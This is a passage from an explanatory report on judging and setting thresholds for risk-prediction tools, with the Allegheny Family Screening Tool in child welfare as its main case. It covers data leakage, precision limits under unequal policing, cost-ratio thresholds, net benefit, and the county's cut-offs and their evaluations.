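The first AUC the county published for its tool, between 0.769 and 0.783, was too high for another reason. The developers had set aside a random 30% of the records for testing, and each child on a referral had a separate record, so one sibling's record could be in the training data and another's in the test data. Siblings often have the same outcome, so the training data contained information about outcomes in the test data.

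Chouldechova and colleagues also found a second leak. The developers had used all the records, including the test records, to choose the model's 71 variables. A copy of the model built without either mistake had an AUC of 0.74. (The two accounts differ on one detail. Chouldechova and colleagues write that the same child could appear in both sets through different referrals, while Vaithianathan and colleagues write that this did not happen.)

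The mistakes inflated the estimate of performance but did not change the scores that staff saw. For the second version, the developers kept all the children on a referral in the same set. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity in identifying child* still uses the old figure, comparing its own model's AUC of 0.62 with an AUC of 0.78 for the Allegheny tool.

### The Surveillance Ceiling

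Unequal record-keeping can also limit a classifier's precision. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen considers tools that count risk markers in a person's record, such as past arrests or missed court dates, and flag anyone with enough of them. Suppose police watch one group more closely, so that people in it who will not commit a violent offence collect more markers than similar people in another group. Pollanen proves that the tool's highest achievable precision is then lower for the closely watched group, even if violent offences are equally common in both. Pollanen calls this the Surveillance Ceiling.

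The proof assumes that people who will offend have the same distribution of markers in both groups, and that each person's markers are independent. Recall is then equal in the two groups at any threshold, but the false positive rate is higher in the more heavily policed group. The likelihood ratio and precision are therefore lower in that group. Adding more markers of the same kind widens the gap between the false positive rates.

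Pollanen illustrates this with ten markers, which are moderately correlated to make the example more realistic, and a prevalence of 3%:

| | Less policed group | More policed group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of each marker among people who will not offend | 15% | 35% |
| Recall | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Precision | 64% | 11% |

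The size of the precision gap depends on the assumptions. If offenders in the more policed group also had somewhat more markers, recall in that group would rise to about 72% and the gap would narrow from about sixfold to fivefold. The theorem applies to tools that count markers equally. A model that gave less weight to the markers most affected by policing might do better.

Data on the COMPAS tool from Broward County fit the theory. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants on average, and a false positive rate 2.9 times as high. Pollanen presents these figures as an illustration because they do not show that policing caused the difference.

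Child welfare data may have a similar problem, because agencies hold more records on families who rely on public services. The Allegheny tool's AUC was 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for other children. Less informative records on Black families could explain this gap, but it could also have other causes.

### Ways to find or bound the missing events

The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of the reports that staff would otherwise close. If the agency in the example investigated 200 of its 1,000 closed reports, it would find about eight events and multiply by five to estimate 40 among all the closed reports. Chance could easily make the count anything from 3 to 13, which would put the estimate between 15 and 65. The agency could sample some kinds of report more heavily, as long as it recorded each report's chance of selection and weighted the results accordingly. The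 burden would fall mainly on families, since about 192 of the 200 investigations would find no event.

Outside records are a less intrusive way to find missing outcomes. Hoedeman, Puiman and colleagues (2022), in *A validated Screening instrument for Child Abuse and Neglect (SCAN)*, used them to test a short questionnaire on 24,963 children in Dutch emergency departments. Experts had assessed only 693 of the 24,095 children who screened negative, and the researchers first counted the rest as not maltreated. This gave 102 events and an AUC of 0.79. When they added reports that regional child abuse centres had received about these children in the three to six months after the visit, the number of events rose to 209 and the AUC fell to 0.64.

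All 107 extra events were among children who had screened negative, so counting them cuts recall by more than half. Some of those reports may have been mistaken, but other cases of abuse probably went unreported.

Statistical methods can help when the records include the factors that determined whose outcomes are known. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate a model's average error at a new hospital using data from another hospital, where doctors ordered the relevant test for only some patients. Their method predicts the model's error for each patient, then corrects the average using patients with known outcomes, giving more weight to the kinds of patients doctors rarely test. In tests on real intensive care records with simulated outcomes, it was the least biased of four methods at the hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original hospital.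 But all four became biased when unrecorded information affected both who was tested and who had the event.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calculates bounds for cases where a judge or other decision-maker knows things that aren't in the data. It gives a single estimate only under the assumption that outcomes are missing at random.

An agency can calculate simple bounds on recall. In the example, the tool flagged 100 of the 1,000 closed reports. Without assumptions, any number of those 100 could be events, and so could any number of the other 900. Recall could be as low as 60/980 (6%) or as high as 160/180 (89%), a range too wide to be useful.

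The range narrows under the modest assumption that a closed report is no more likely to involve an event than an investigated report with the same flag status. There are then at most 15 unseen events among the flagged reports and 30 among the others, so recall lies between 60/110 (55%) and 75/95 (79%). The assumption is plausible if staff are better than chance at choosing what to investigate, but the county's reviews of critical incidents show that they sometimes choose badly.

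## How should the threshold be set?

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an event than to raise a false alarm. An agency that can put a number on this can calculate the threshold directly.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives someone a probability p of having the event. Leaving the person unflagged does harm only if they have the event, and flagging them does harm only if they don't. Let a false alarm do one unit of harm and a missed event R units, so that R is the cost ratio. The expected harm is then p × R without a flag and 1 − p with one. Flagging is the better choice when

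p × R > 1 − p

Solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = 1 / (1 + R)

| Cost ratio (R) | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

R is also the largest number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one more event.

The harm of a missed event here means only the harm that a flag would have avoided. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show how to calculate it for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or become seriously ill, which they put at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a cancer that doctors find and treat, 5% for unnecessary surgery and 0% for a healthy patient left alone. Finding a cancer therefore avoids 80 percentage points of harm and an unnecessary operation adds 5, so R is 80/5 = 16 and the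 threshold is 1/17, or about 6%.

This correction matters more when the response to a flag is weak. Suppose an event is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary phone call, and calls prevent 17% of events, as in the simulation by Ross and colleagues. Calling someone who would otherwise have the event avoids 170 units of harm on average and causes one, so R is 169 and the threshold is 0.6%. An agency that assumed calls always work would set it at 0.1%.

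The cost ratio therefore depends on the action being considered, not the model. Wynants and colleagues note that invasive surgery would typically need a higher threshold than an MRI scan. An agency could likewise use one model with two thresholds, a low one for offering help and a higher one for starting an investigation.

### The same rule on the ROC curve

Lowering the threshold slightly moves the model up and to the right along its ROC curve. Per person screened, the extra false alarms do harm equal to (1 − prevalence) × the rise in the false positive rate. The extra events caught avoid harm equal to R × prevalence × the rise in recall. The move is worthwhile as long as

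rise in recall / rise in false positive rate > (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × R)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. The best threshold is where the slope falls to the value on the right, which is 99/50 = 1.98 at a prevalence of 1% and a cost ratio of 50. Each of Model B's four risk tiers is a straight section of its curve:

| Model B's tier | Event rate | Non-events per event | ROC slope | Flag at R = 50? |
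| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 9.2% | 9.9 | 10 | Yes |
| Second | 5.3% | 17.8 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Third | 1.0% | 99 | 1 | No |
| Bottom | 0.17% | 594 | 0.17 | No |

All three columns of figures lead to the same decision. A tier is worth flagging if its event rate is above 2.0%, which is equivalent to having fewer than 50 non-events per event or a slope above 1.98. The slope can be used even if the scores aren't probabilities, but it does require knowing the prevalence.

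### The cheapest model at each cost ratio

The same reasoning can be used to choose between models. The total harm from a model's errors, or expected cost, is

expected cost = R × missed events + false alarms

These are the costs per 10,000 people for the options that matter, with the lowest in each row in bold:

| R | Flag no one | A, top tier | B, top two tiers | B, top three tiers | C, top three tiers | Flag everyone |
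| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | **50** | 55 | 1,010 | 3,965 | 5,944 | 9,900 |
| 1 | 100 | **90** | 1,030 | 3,970 | 5,948 | 9,900 |
| 10 | 1,000 | **720** | 1,390 | 4,060 | 6,020 | 9,900 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 3,520 | **2,990** | 4,460 | 6,340 | 9,900 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 14,020 | 8,990 | **5,960** | 7,540 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 70,020 | 40,990 | 13,960 | 13,940 | **9,900** |

The best option changes where two costs are equal. For example, Model A's top tier costs 70R + 20 and Model B's top two tiers cost 40R + 990, which are equal at R = 32.3. The full set of rules is:

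| Cost ratio | Cheapest option | People flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.67 | Flag no one | 0 |
| 0.67 to 32 | Model A, top tier | 50 |
| 32 to 99 | Model B, top two tiers | 1,050 |
| 99 to 594 | Model B, top three tiers | 4,050 |
| Above 594 | Flag everyone | 10,000 |

Model C is not the best choice at any threshold. Flagging its top three tiers gives a lower total loss than flagging Model B's only when R is above 990, and at those values flagging everyone gives a lower loss than either.

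Choosing a model by accuracy is equivalent to setting R = 1, so only the total number of errors matters. An agency that does this treats missing a child in danger as no worse than one unnecessary investigation.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers usually express the same trade-off as net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / people − (false positives / people) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the threshold, and t / (1 − t) equals 1/R. Each false positive therefore cancels out 1/R of a true positive. At R = 50, the calculations for Models A and B are:

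- Model B, top two tiers: 60/10,000 − (990/10,000)/50 = 0.0040
- Model A, top tier: 30/10,000 − (20/10,000)/50 = 0.0030

Model B's 990 false alarms offset about 20 of its 60 true positives, so using it is as good as catching 40 events with no false alarms, compared with about 30 for Model A. Net benefit always looks small when events are rare, because it cannot exceed the prevalence, here 0.01.

Net benefit and expected cost agree about which option is best at any given cost ratio, since

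expected cost = R × (events − people × net benefit)

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives two tests of whether a model is worth using. A model has a higher net benefit than flagging no one exactly when its precision is above the threshold, and a higher net benefit than flagging everyone exactly when the event rate among unflagged people is below the threshold. At R = 50 the threshold is 2.0%, but Model C's precision at its shipped setting is 1.5%. Its net benefit there is −0.0027, so the agency would do better to flag no one.

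Passing both tests does not show that the threshold is right. If Model B flagged its top three tiers at R = 50, its precision would be 2.2% and its net benefit 0.0011. That is better than flagging no one, but only about a quarter of the net benefit of flagging just the top two tiers. The third tier has an event rate of only 1.0%, but the higher rates in the top two tiers raise the overall precision. An agency should therefore check the event rate among the lowest-scoring people it flags, as well as its overall precision.

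### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with lines for flagging everyone and flagging no one. The table gives points on the curves for the three models, assuming each tier's predicted risk equals its event rate. The figures are net benefit × 10,000, and flagging no one always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold | R | Model A | Model B | Model C | Flag everyone |
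| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 999 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 50 | 70 | 62 | 50 |
| 1% | 99 | 40 | 50 | 32 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 30 | 40 | 5 | −102 |
| 5% | 19 | 29 | 8 | 0 | −421 |
| 10% | 9 | 28 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

At a threshold of 0.1%, every tier of every model is worth flagging, so the models add nothing. At 10%, only Model A's top tier is worth flagging. Model B has the higher net benefit from the bottom tiers' thresholds up to about 3%, where its curve crosses Model A's.

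*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) explains that decision curves are designed for comparing models at the same threshold. Comparing or adding up net benefits across thresholds assumes that a missed event does the same harm at all of them, which is often false. In prostate cancer screening, for example, a biopsy may be justified at a lower risk for a younger man than for an older one, partly because the younger man has more years of life to lose if doctors miss a cancer.

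### Common shortcuts

Many researchers set thresholds without estimating costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reviewed work at three machine learning conferences and found that most evaluations used either a fixed threshold or a fixed number of top-ranked cases. Each of the usual shortcuts implies a cost ratio, which may depend on the model:

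| Shortcut | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold of 0.5 | R = 1, flags 50 | R = 1, flags 0 | R = 1, flags 0 |
| Highest Youden's index | R = 99, flags 1,040 | R = 99, flags 1,050 or 4,050 | R = 99, flags 6,032 |
| Highest F1 | R = 4, flags 50 | R = 18, flags 1,050 | R = 44, flags 1,015 |
| Recall of 90% | R = 198, flags 8,010 | R = 99 to 594, flags 4,050 | R = 90, flags 5,850 |

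Much software uses a default threshold of 0.5. This suits an agency only if a missed event and a false alarm are equally bad, and when events are rare, it will often flag no one.

Youden's index is recall + specificity − 1. It is highest where the ROC slope is 1, so choosing the threshold that maximizes it amounts to setting R = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) objects that this ratio changes with prevalence and may be unrelated to what the decision-maker wants. The ratio is 9 at a prevalence of 10% and 999 at 0.1%, although rarity does not make a missed event more harmful. (Smits gives the ratio as one minus the prevalence, which is the missed event's share of the combined harm of one missed event and one false alarm.) In the example, Model B's index is 0.50 whether it flags 1,050 people or 4,050, so the index can't help the agency choose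 between these thresholds, although flagging 4,050 would nearly quadruple its workload.

F1 has the opposite problem because its implied ratio varies by model, from 4 for Model A to 44 for Model C.

Wynants and colleagues give results for ADNEX that show how much a shortcut can cost. Ovarian cancer was common in their data, with a prevalence of 41%. Applying their cost ratio of 16 to 1,000 such patients gives these results:

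| Threshold | Reason for choosing it | Missed cancers | False alarms | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | Based on costs | 8 | 230 | 360 |
| 10% | Common recommendation | 12 | 177 | 370 |
| 31% | Fewest errors | 49 | 89 | 870 |
| 41% | Equal to the prevalence | 70 | 71 | 1,190 |
| 50% | Default | 98 | 59 | 1,630 |

The default threshold costs more than four times as much as the cost-based one. The difference between 6% and 10% is too small to matter. Wynants and colleagues add that a threshold chosen to fit one dataset, such as the 31%, may differ in another sample from the same population.

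### Recall targets

A recall target is easier to defend than the other shortcuts. "Catch at least 90% of events" is easy to explain to the public, and an inspector can check it later without knowing anything about probabilities, if the agency can find out about the events it missed. The target also guards against an agency quietly raising its threshold to save money.

But the target doesn't determine how many false alarms are acceptable, and Van Calster and colleagues object to it for this reason. Suppose Model B's ROC curve stays fixed while prevalence changes. Reaching 90% recall always means flagging the top three tiers, which is the best choice only within a certain range of cost ratios:

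| Prevalence | Cost ratios at which 90% recall is best for Model B |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 to 54 |
| 1% | 99 to 594 |
| 0.1% | 999 to 5,994 |

An agency that thinks a missed event is 30 times as bad as a false alarm would be right to require 90% recall when prevalence is 10%, but wrong to require it when prevalence is 1%. At 1%, it would flag 3,000 extra people to find 30 more events, a gain it considers worth only 900 false alarms.

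A recall target also allows a weak model to flag more cases, such as Model A's 8,010. It is better to set the threshold from the cost ratio, then work out the recall it should produce and publish that figure as a standard for later audits.

### Limited capacity

Many agencies can handle only a certain number of cases. An agency that can investigate k people then sets the threshold by rank, flagging the k people with the highest scores. This method uses only the order of the scores, so it can work with a poorly calibrated model, such as the naive Bayes model that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested.

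A rank cut-off still implies a cost ratio, which is the number of non-events per event among the last people flagged. With Model B it would be:

| Cases the agency can handle | Risk of the last person flagged | Implied cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.2% | 9.9 |
| 500 | 5.3% | 17.8 |
| 2,000 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 5,000 | 0.17% | 594 |

An agency should publish this number with its cut-off. An agency that can investigate only 500 people leaves out others with a 5.3% risk. If it believes that a missed event is 50 times as bad as a false alarm (R = 50), it should investigate anyone with a risk above 2.0%, so it has a reason to hire more staff. The agency with 5,000 places doesn't have to fill them all. At R = 50 it should leave most of them unused, because they would go to people with a risk below 2.0%.

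Capacity can also change which model is best. At R = 50 with no capacity limit, Model B's best net benefit is 0.0040, compared with 0.0030 for Model A. If the agency can handle only 500 cases, Model B's net benefit falls to 0.0021 while Model A's stays at 0.0030.

In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) call the net benefit that remains when resources are limited "realized net benefit". They consider a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care when only three beds are free. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then does more harm. They suggest making these calculations before a hospital starts using a model.

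The threshold is also harder to set when a flag may not lead to action. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies services where a flag only makes it more likely that someone receives help. In its example, 100 people have risks spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the model ranks them perfectly. Each person has a 60% chance of asking for the service if flagged and a 10% chance if not. When there are more requests than the service can meet, it picks among them at random.

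With 40 places, flagging the top 40 people produces only 30 requests, so ten places go unused. Flagging 60 fills them all and raises the expected number of true cases served from 21 to 26. With ten places, Chan and colleagues find that it is best to flag about 30 people, because flagging more brings in lower-risk people who compete for the same places. Flagging 40 is only slightly worse (7.0 true cases served compared with 7.1). Flagging only enough people to fill the places would be much worse. Ten people would ask without any flags, so the service would flag no one and serve only five true cases.

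In Chan and colleagues' simulation, based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, using common thresholds meant serving up to 40% fewer true cases than using the best one. When each model used its own best threshold, one with an AUC of 0.806 served up to 22.8% more true cases than one with an AUC of 0.826. The researchers mention child welfare hotlines as another use, but their measure of success counts only true cases served. In their model, a false alarm does harm only by taking up a place, whereas an unnecessary child welfare investigation also harms the family.

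### When the probabilities are wrong

The formula 1 / (1 + R) works only if the model's probabilities are right. Suppose an agency with a cost ratio of 50 flags everyone whose predicted risk is at least 2.0%, but the predictions are too high or too low:

| Model and predictions | People flagged | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B, correct | 1,050 | 0.0040 |
| B, twice the true risk | 4,050 | 0.0011 |
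| B, a third of the true risk | 109 | 0.0008 |
| C, correct | 1,015 | 0.0005 |
| C, twice the true risk | 6,032 | −0.0027 |

The errors leave each model's AUC unchanged, but they remove about three quarters of Model B's net benefit and make Model C worse than using no model. Hoessly explains why the damage depends on the threshold. Overestimating risk flags more low-risk people, which can make a model worse than flagging no one, especially when the threshold is above the prevalence. Underestimating risk leaves high-risk people unflagged, which can make a model worse than flagging everyone, especially when the threshold is below the prevalence.

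One solution is to try every cut-off on local data and keep the one with the lowest expected cost. When Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX with a cost ratio of 9, the best cut-off was 6% instead of the theoretical 10%, because the model was underestimating risk. Another solution is to recalibrate the scores and keep the theoretical threshold. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a second line to a decision curve to show the highest net benefit that recalibration could achieve. A large gap between the lines means that recalibrating the existing model would help.

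Both solutions need enough local events. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known. Trained on 3,000 patients with an event rate of 3%, a form of logistic regression and two newer neural networks produced well-calibrated risks in only 35% to 50% of samples. In tests on real data, none of the models stayed calibrated when the event rate changed, but recalibrating on 500 local patients largely fixed this. Recalibrating on fewer patients can make calibration worse, as it did in simulations when models built on 500 patients were recalibrated on 100. At a prevalence of 1%, 500 people would include only about five events, so an agency looking for rare events would probably need many more people.

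### Who should set the cost ratio?

Wynants and colleagues argue that a statistician can't find the best threshold in the data, because the data contain no information about how bad each error is. In medicine, the researchers give patients' views more weight than doctors', and the two often differ. A patient who knows their own risk can sometimes choose their own threshold, since the same person risks both a missed disease and unnecessary treatment.

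In child welfare, however, the child suffers if the agency misses abuse, while a false alarm burdens the whole family, and neither the child nor the family has agreed to the trade-off. This is a reason for a publicly accountable body to set the ratio after hearing from parents, people who were in care as children, and staff. The model's developer can work out the consequences of each ratio but has no special authority to choose one.

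The usual way to elicit a ratio is to ask how many false alarms someone would accept to find one event. Wynants and colleagues recommend asking for a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians in several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting from 19 down to 1.5 false alarms for each event found.

When officials are asked how many false alarms they would accept for each event found, the question has to be about the last people flagged. Suppose an official answers "up to 50 unnecessary investigations for each child we find". If staff treat this as an average, they can flag Model B's top three tiers, which together produce 44 false alarms per event. But the third tier alone produces 99 per event, so the official's answer justifies flagging only the top two tiers, or 1,050 people instead of 4,050.

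An agency's current practice can also help estimate R. With no model, flagging everyone is better than flagging no one only if R is above (1 − prevalence) / prevalence, which is 99 in the example. An agency that could investigate everyone but chooses not to is acting as if R were below 99. Similarly, Van Calster and colleagues note that in medicine, if doctors would not intervene without more information, sensible thresholds are usually above the prevalence. They caution that limited resources can complicate this.

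A wide range of ratios may be enough to settle the choice. If everyone's answer falls between 40 and 90, Model B's top two tiers are best for all of them. If the answers run from 10 to 60, they don't settle the choice between Models A and B, but a wrong choice near the boundary raises the expected cost only slightly. If an agency's true ratio were 40, its expected cost would be only 9% higher with Model A's top tier than with Model B's top two. To compare models over a whole range, Flores and colleagues propose a version of the Brier score that covers only the thresholds the agency considers reasonable.

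Any threshold implies a ratio, or at least a range of ratios, between the harm of a child's death and the harm of a frightening visit from a caseworker. This is the standard reply to some people's objection that the two harms are different in kind, so it may seem wrong to say that one equals 50 or 500 of the other. The shipped threshold is correct only for ratios between 0.67 and 48.5 for Model A, between 17.8 and 99 for Model B, and between 90 and 495 for Model C. An agency that installs Model C without discussing this ratio has still chosen to investigate 90 families for each additional child it finds in the third tier.

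The reply shows that an agency can't avoid the trade-off, but not that any one cost ratio is correct or that only costs matter. A law might forbid an intrusive investigation without specific grounds for suspicion, however high the cost ratio. A single ratio also ignores differences in severity between events, as recall does. An agency can deal with both problems by applying legal limits first and then using separate models or ratios for events of different severity.

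Writing the ratio down also has a practical benefit. If one office turns away families with a 5% risk while another investigates families with a 0.2% risk of the same harm, moving 1,000 investigations from the second office to the first would find about 50 events instead of two. Even someone who refuses to weigh a death against an unnecessary visit can see that this is an improvement, because the same number of investigations would find more children.

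## How did Allegheny County decide which reports to flag, and what followed?

Allegheny County's screening tool sorts reports into groups, and a report's group can determine what happens to it unless a supervisor objects. The county chose its first high-risk cut-off mainly to catch child deaths and near-deaths. Its published reasons did not include a ratio for weighing missed cases against false alarms.

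### From a score to a default

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every allegation of abuse or severe neglect, which made up about a fifth of Allegheny County's reports in 2017. Staff can choose whether to investigate the rest, most of which concern neglect. They use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool only to help make that choice.

Each child receives a score from 1 to 20 based on their predicted risk of removal from home within two years. Each score covers 5% of the children in the development data, so a score of 20 puts a child's predicted risk in the top 5%. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that about 55% of reports where a child scored 20 ended in a removal.

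Screeners see only one result per report, based on the highest score of any child in the household, which raises the number of flags. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of children, but 24% of reports received the high-risk flag in 2019. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with one child would have a 15% chance of a score that high, and a family with three would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³). Siblings share much of their data, so the real difference is smaller, but larger families are still more likely to be flagged.

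The ACLU gives the example of a report about a five-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings aged 10 and 15 have scores of 10 and 18. The whole family gets the high-risk flag because of the 15-year-old's score.

The rules have changed twice:

| Period | Investigate by default | Close by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Highest removal score of about 18 or more | No such rule |
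| November 2018 to October 2019 | Highest score above 17 and a child aged 16 or younger (24% of reports) | Highest score below 11 and all children at least 12 (4% of reports) |
| From 26 October 2019 | Same | Highest score of 12 or less and all children at least 7 |

Supervisors can override either default, but they must document their reasons for closing a high-risk report. In the groups with a default, screeners see a label instead of a number. For all other reports, which made up 72% of the total in 2019, screeners see the number and decide for themselves.

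The first version also had a model that predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that model in 2018, partly because high scores could reflect custody disputes that produced many calls.

A 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives the same rules as the last row, except that the high-risk age limit is under 16. In October 2026, the county's web page on the tool still described it as in use but gave no cut-offs, so the rules may have changed since 2024. The page also described the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm", although the model predicts removals.

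### The reasons for the cut-offs

The developers explained the first high-risk cut-off in a 2017 methodology report, reprinted in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The aim was to catch as many "Act 33" children as possible. These children died or nearly died in circumstances that the state law of that name requires officials to review. County leaders considered them the highest priority.

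The cut-off flagged 24% of reports and caught 60 of 123 Act 33 cases, which are deaths and near-deaths. Its recall was therefore 49% (95% interval 40% to 58%), about twice what random flagging would achieve. But many of these events happened before the report or at about the same time. Only 18 of the reports came more than 50 days before the event, early enough that an investigation might have prevented it. The developers used the cases as a sign that a family was at high risk, not as events the tool could have prevented.

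Vaithianathan and colleagues later looked only at deaths and near-deaths more than 50 days after a report. With the second version of the tool, each extra point on the score was associated with an increase of 0.074 per 1,000 in the probability of such an event (interval 0.040 to 0.108). Scores therefore have some link with the worst outcomes, but this result doesn't show where the cut-off should be.

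The aim of catching as many cases as possible doesn't explain the cut-off either, because a lower one would always catch more. Something else must have limited the number of flags, probably how many investigations the county could carry out.

The developers compared the model with simpler rules at equal flag rates. One rule flags any report involving someone named in at least two other reports during the past year. It flagged 21% of reports, and 15% of those led to a removal within two years. Of the 21% of reports with the highest model scores, 27% led to one. The model would therefore find 1.8 times as many removals for the same number of investigations.

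The low-risk cut-off is less well explained. In the second version's test data, the group closed by default had a removal rate of 7.6%. Under the threshold rule, closing these reports makes sense only if missing a removal is less than about 12 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. The true limit may be higher, because the data include only reports that staff had chosen to investigate. In its 2024 summary, the county attributes changes in its policies to leadership, suggestions from frontline staff and its own data analysis.

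Two ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, reviewed the tool before its launch. Their review appears in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), an earlier edition of the same collection. They concluded that using the tool was ethical because staff made more errors when deciding without it, and that the county should judge the tool against that alternative. They recommended that the county respond to flags supportively and with as little intrusion as possible, to reduce the harm of false alarms.

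The review doesn't weigh false positives against false negatives. It suggests that a higher threshold could reduce both, but raising a given model's threshold reduces false positives but causes the model to miss more events. Its strongest claim is that an ethical objection to the most accurate instrument is hard to imagine. That may be a good reason to choose one model over another, but it doesn't help an agency decide how many families to flag.

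Chouldechova and colleagues described the first version of the tool in a 2018 paper. According to the ACLU, they called the use of ventiles "not a principled decision".

### How many false alarms for each correct flag?

The answer depends heavily on which reports and which removals are counted:

| Who received the flag | Event | Precision | False alarms per correct flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
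| Second version, test data, investigated reports only | Removal of any child on the report within two years | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| First version, development data, including closed reports | Removal within two years | 22.3% | 3.5 |
| Second version, children flagged in 2019–20 | Removal of that child within 180 days | 8.2% | 11 |

The last row is calculated from counts that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince published. The first row is the most favorable because it leaves out reports that staff closed and counts a report as correct if any child on it enters care within two years.

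The county's cost ratio depends on the last reports flagged, those with a score of 18, so the 1.1 in the first row, an average over all flagged reports, does not measure it. In the same data, about 13% of unflagged reports ended in a removal, or 6.8 non-events per event. If risk rises steadily with the score, the ratio at the cut-off is between 1.1 and 6.8.

That range describes only the score. The flag can change the decision only for reports that staff would otherwise have closed. In the first version's development data, staff had already investigated 75% of the reports the tool would flag, so the new default could affect only the other 25%. To estimate the flag's benefit, the county would need to know how many of those reports involved a child in danger and how much an investigation would have helped.

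The number of flags per case also depends on which event is counted, so a cut-off that looks cautious when judged by removals can look very broad when judged by deaths. About 0.1% of the records in the development data involved an Act 33 case. Flagged reports were about twice as likely as average to involve one, so there were roughly 500 flags for each case.

### What staff did with the flags

Flagging a report can protect a child only if staff then investigate it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff investigated only 61% of the reports with a "mandatory" flag between December 2016 and November 2018, compared with 47% of reports in the next group down, 42% of medium-risk reports and 31% of low-risk ones.

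A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The first version's flag had a recall of about 55% for removals within two years (0.24 × 0.223 / 0.097). Staff investigated 61% of flagged reports and, given an overall rate of 41%, about 35% of the others. If their choices within each group had been no better than chance, the recall of the whole process would have been

0.55 × 0.61 + 0.45 × 0.35 = 49%

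Following every flag would have raised this to 71%, but the county would have investigated 51% of reports instead of 41%.

Staff probably did better than chance at choosing which flags to override. In 2019–20, they closed the reports of 928 children with a high-risk flag, and 2.8% of these children were in care within 180 days, compared with 9.3% of the 4,185 flagged children they investigated. Some of this gap arose because investigations themselves lead to removals. The children whose flags were overridden accounted for only about 26 of the 774 removals in that period, so following every flag would have added little to recall.

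During the tool's first year, a technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores, which provided another test of staff judgement. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied this period in 2020, and the county's 2024 summary describes their results. Screeners' decisions had moved closer to the model's predictions after the tool was introduced, but when the displayed score was wrong, their decisions matched the correct score better than the displayed one. Screeners could see the family records that the model used, as well as the details of the allegation.

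This is good evidence that staff did not follow the tool blindly. But Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) note in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the fault affected a small fraction of reports and that most wrong scores were close to the right ones. The evidence therefore doesn't show what staff would do about a large error.

Screeners also did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, according to interviews by Kawakami and colleagues in 2022, cited in the county's summary. Some reran the tool with slightly different information to find out. Others felt pressure to follow it, or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it.

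### Did the tool improve screening?

The county decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, so evaluators compared decisions before and after the tool's launch. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's first evaluation, published in 2019, covered about 31,000 children reported in the 19 months before the launch and 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They used regressions to adjust for changes in the families reported, and an interrupted time series to look for breaks in monthly trends.

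The share of investigated children who needed further help rose, though the improvement faded somewhat over time. Evaluators counted a child as needing help if investigators opened a case or, failing that, if someone reported the child again within two months. The investigators had not seen the scores, which makes the increase more convincing. The tool did not reduce new reports about children after staff had closed the first report. Among children aged 4 to 6, such reports rose slightly, probably because the county had also stopped requiring home visits for that age group.

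The second evaluation, from 2023, compared the same early period with October 2019 to October 2020, when the second version was in use. It grouped children in both periods by the second version's score:

| Group | Investigated before the tool | Investigated in 2019–20 | Change after adjustment, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk default | 31% | 19% | −7 |
| Low | 36% | 27% | −5 |
| Medium | 47% | 40% | −4 |
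| High | 52% | 53% | −1 |
| High-risk default | 51% | 82% | +21 |
| All | 45% | 50% | +2 |

Before the tool, staff were no more likely to investigate the highest-risk group than the group below it. Afterward, investigations changed substantially in the highest-risk group, which had a new default, but barely changed in the "high" group, where screeners saw a score but no default. This suggests that the default mattered more than the information in the score.

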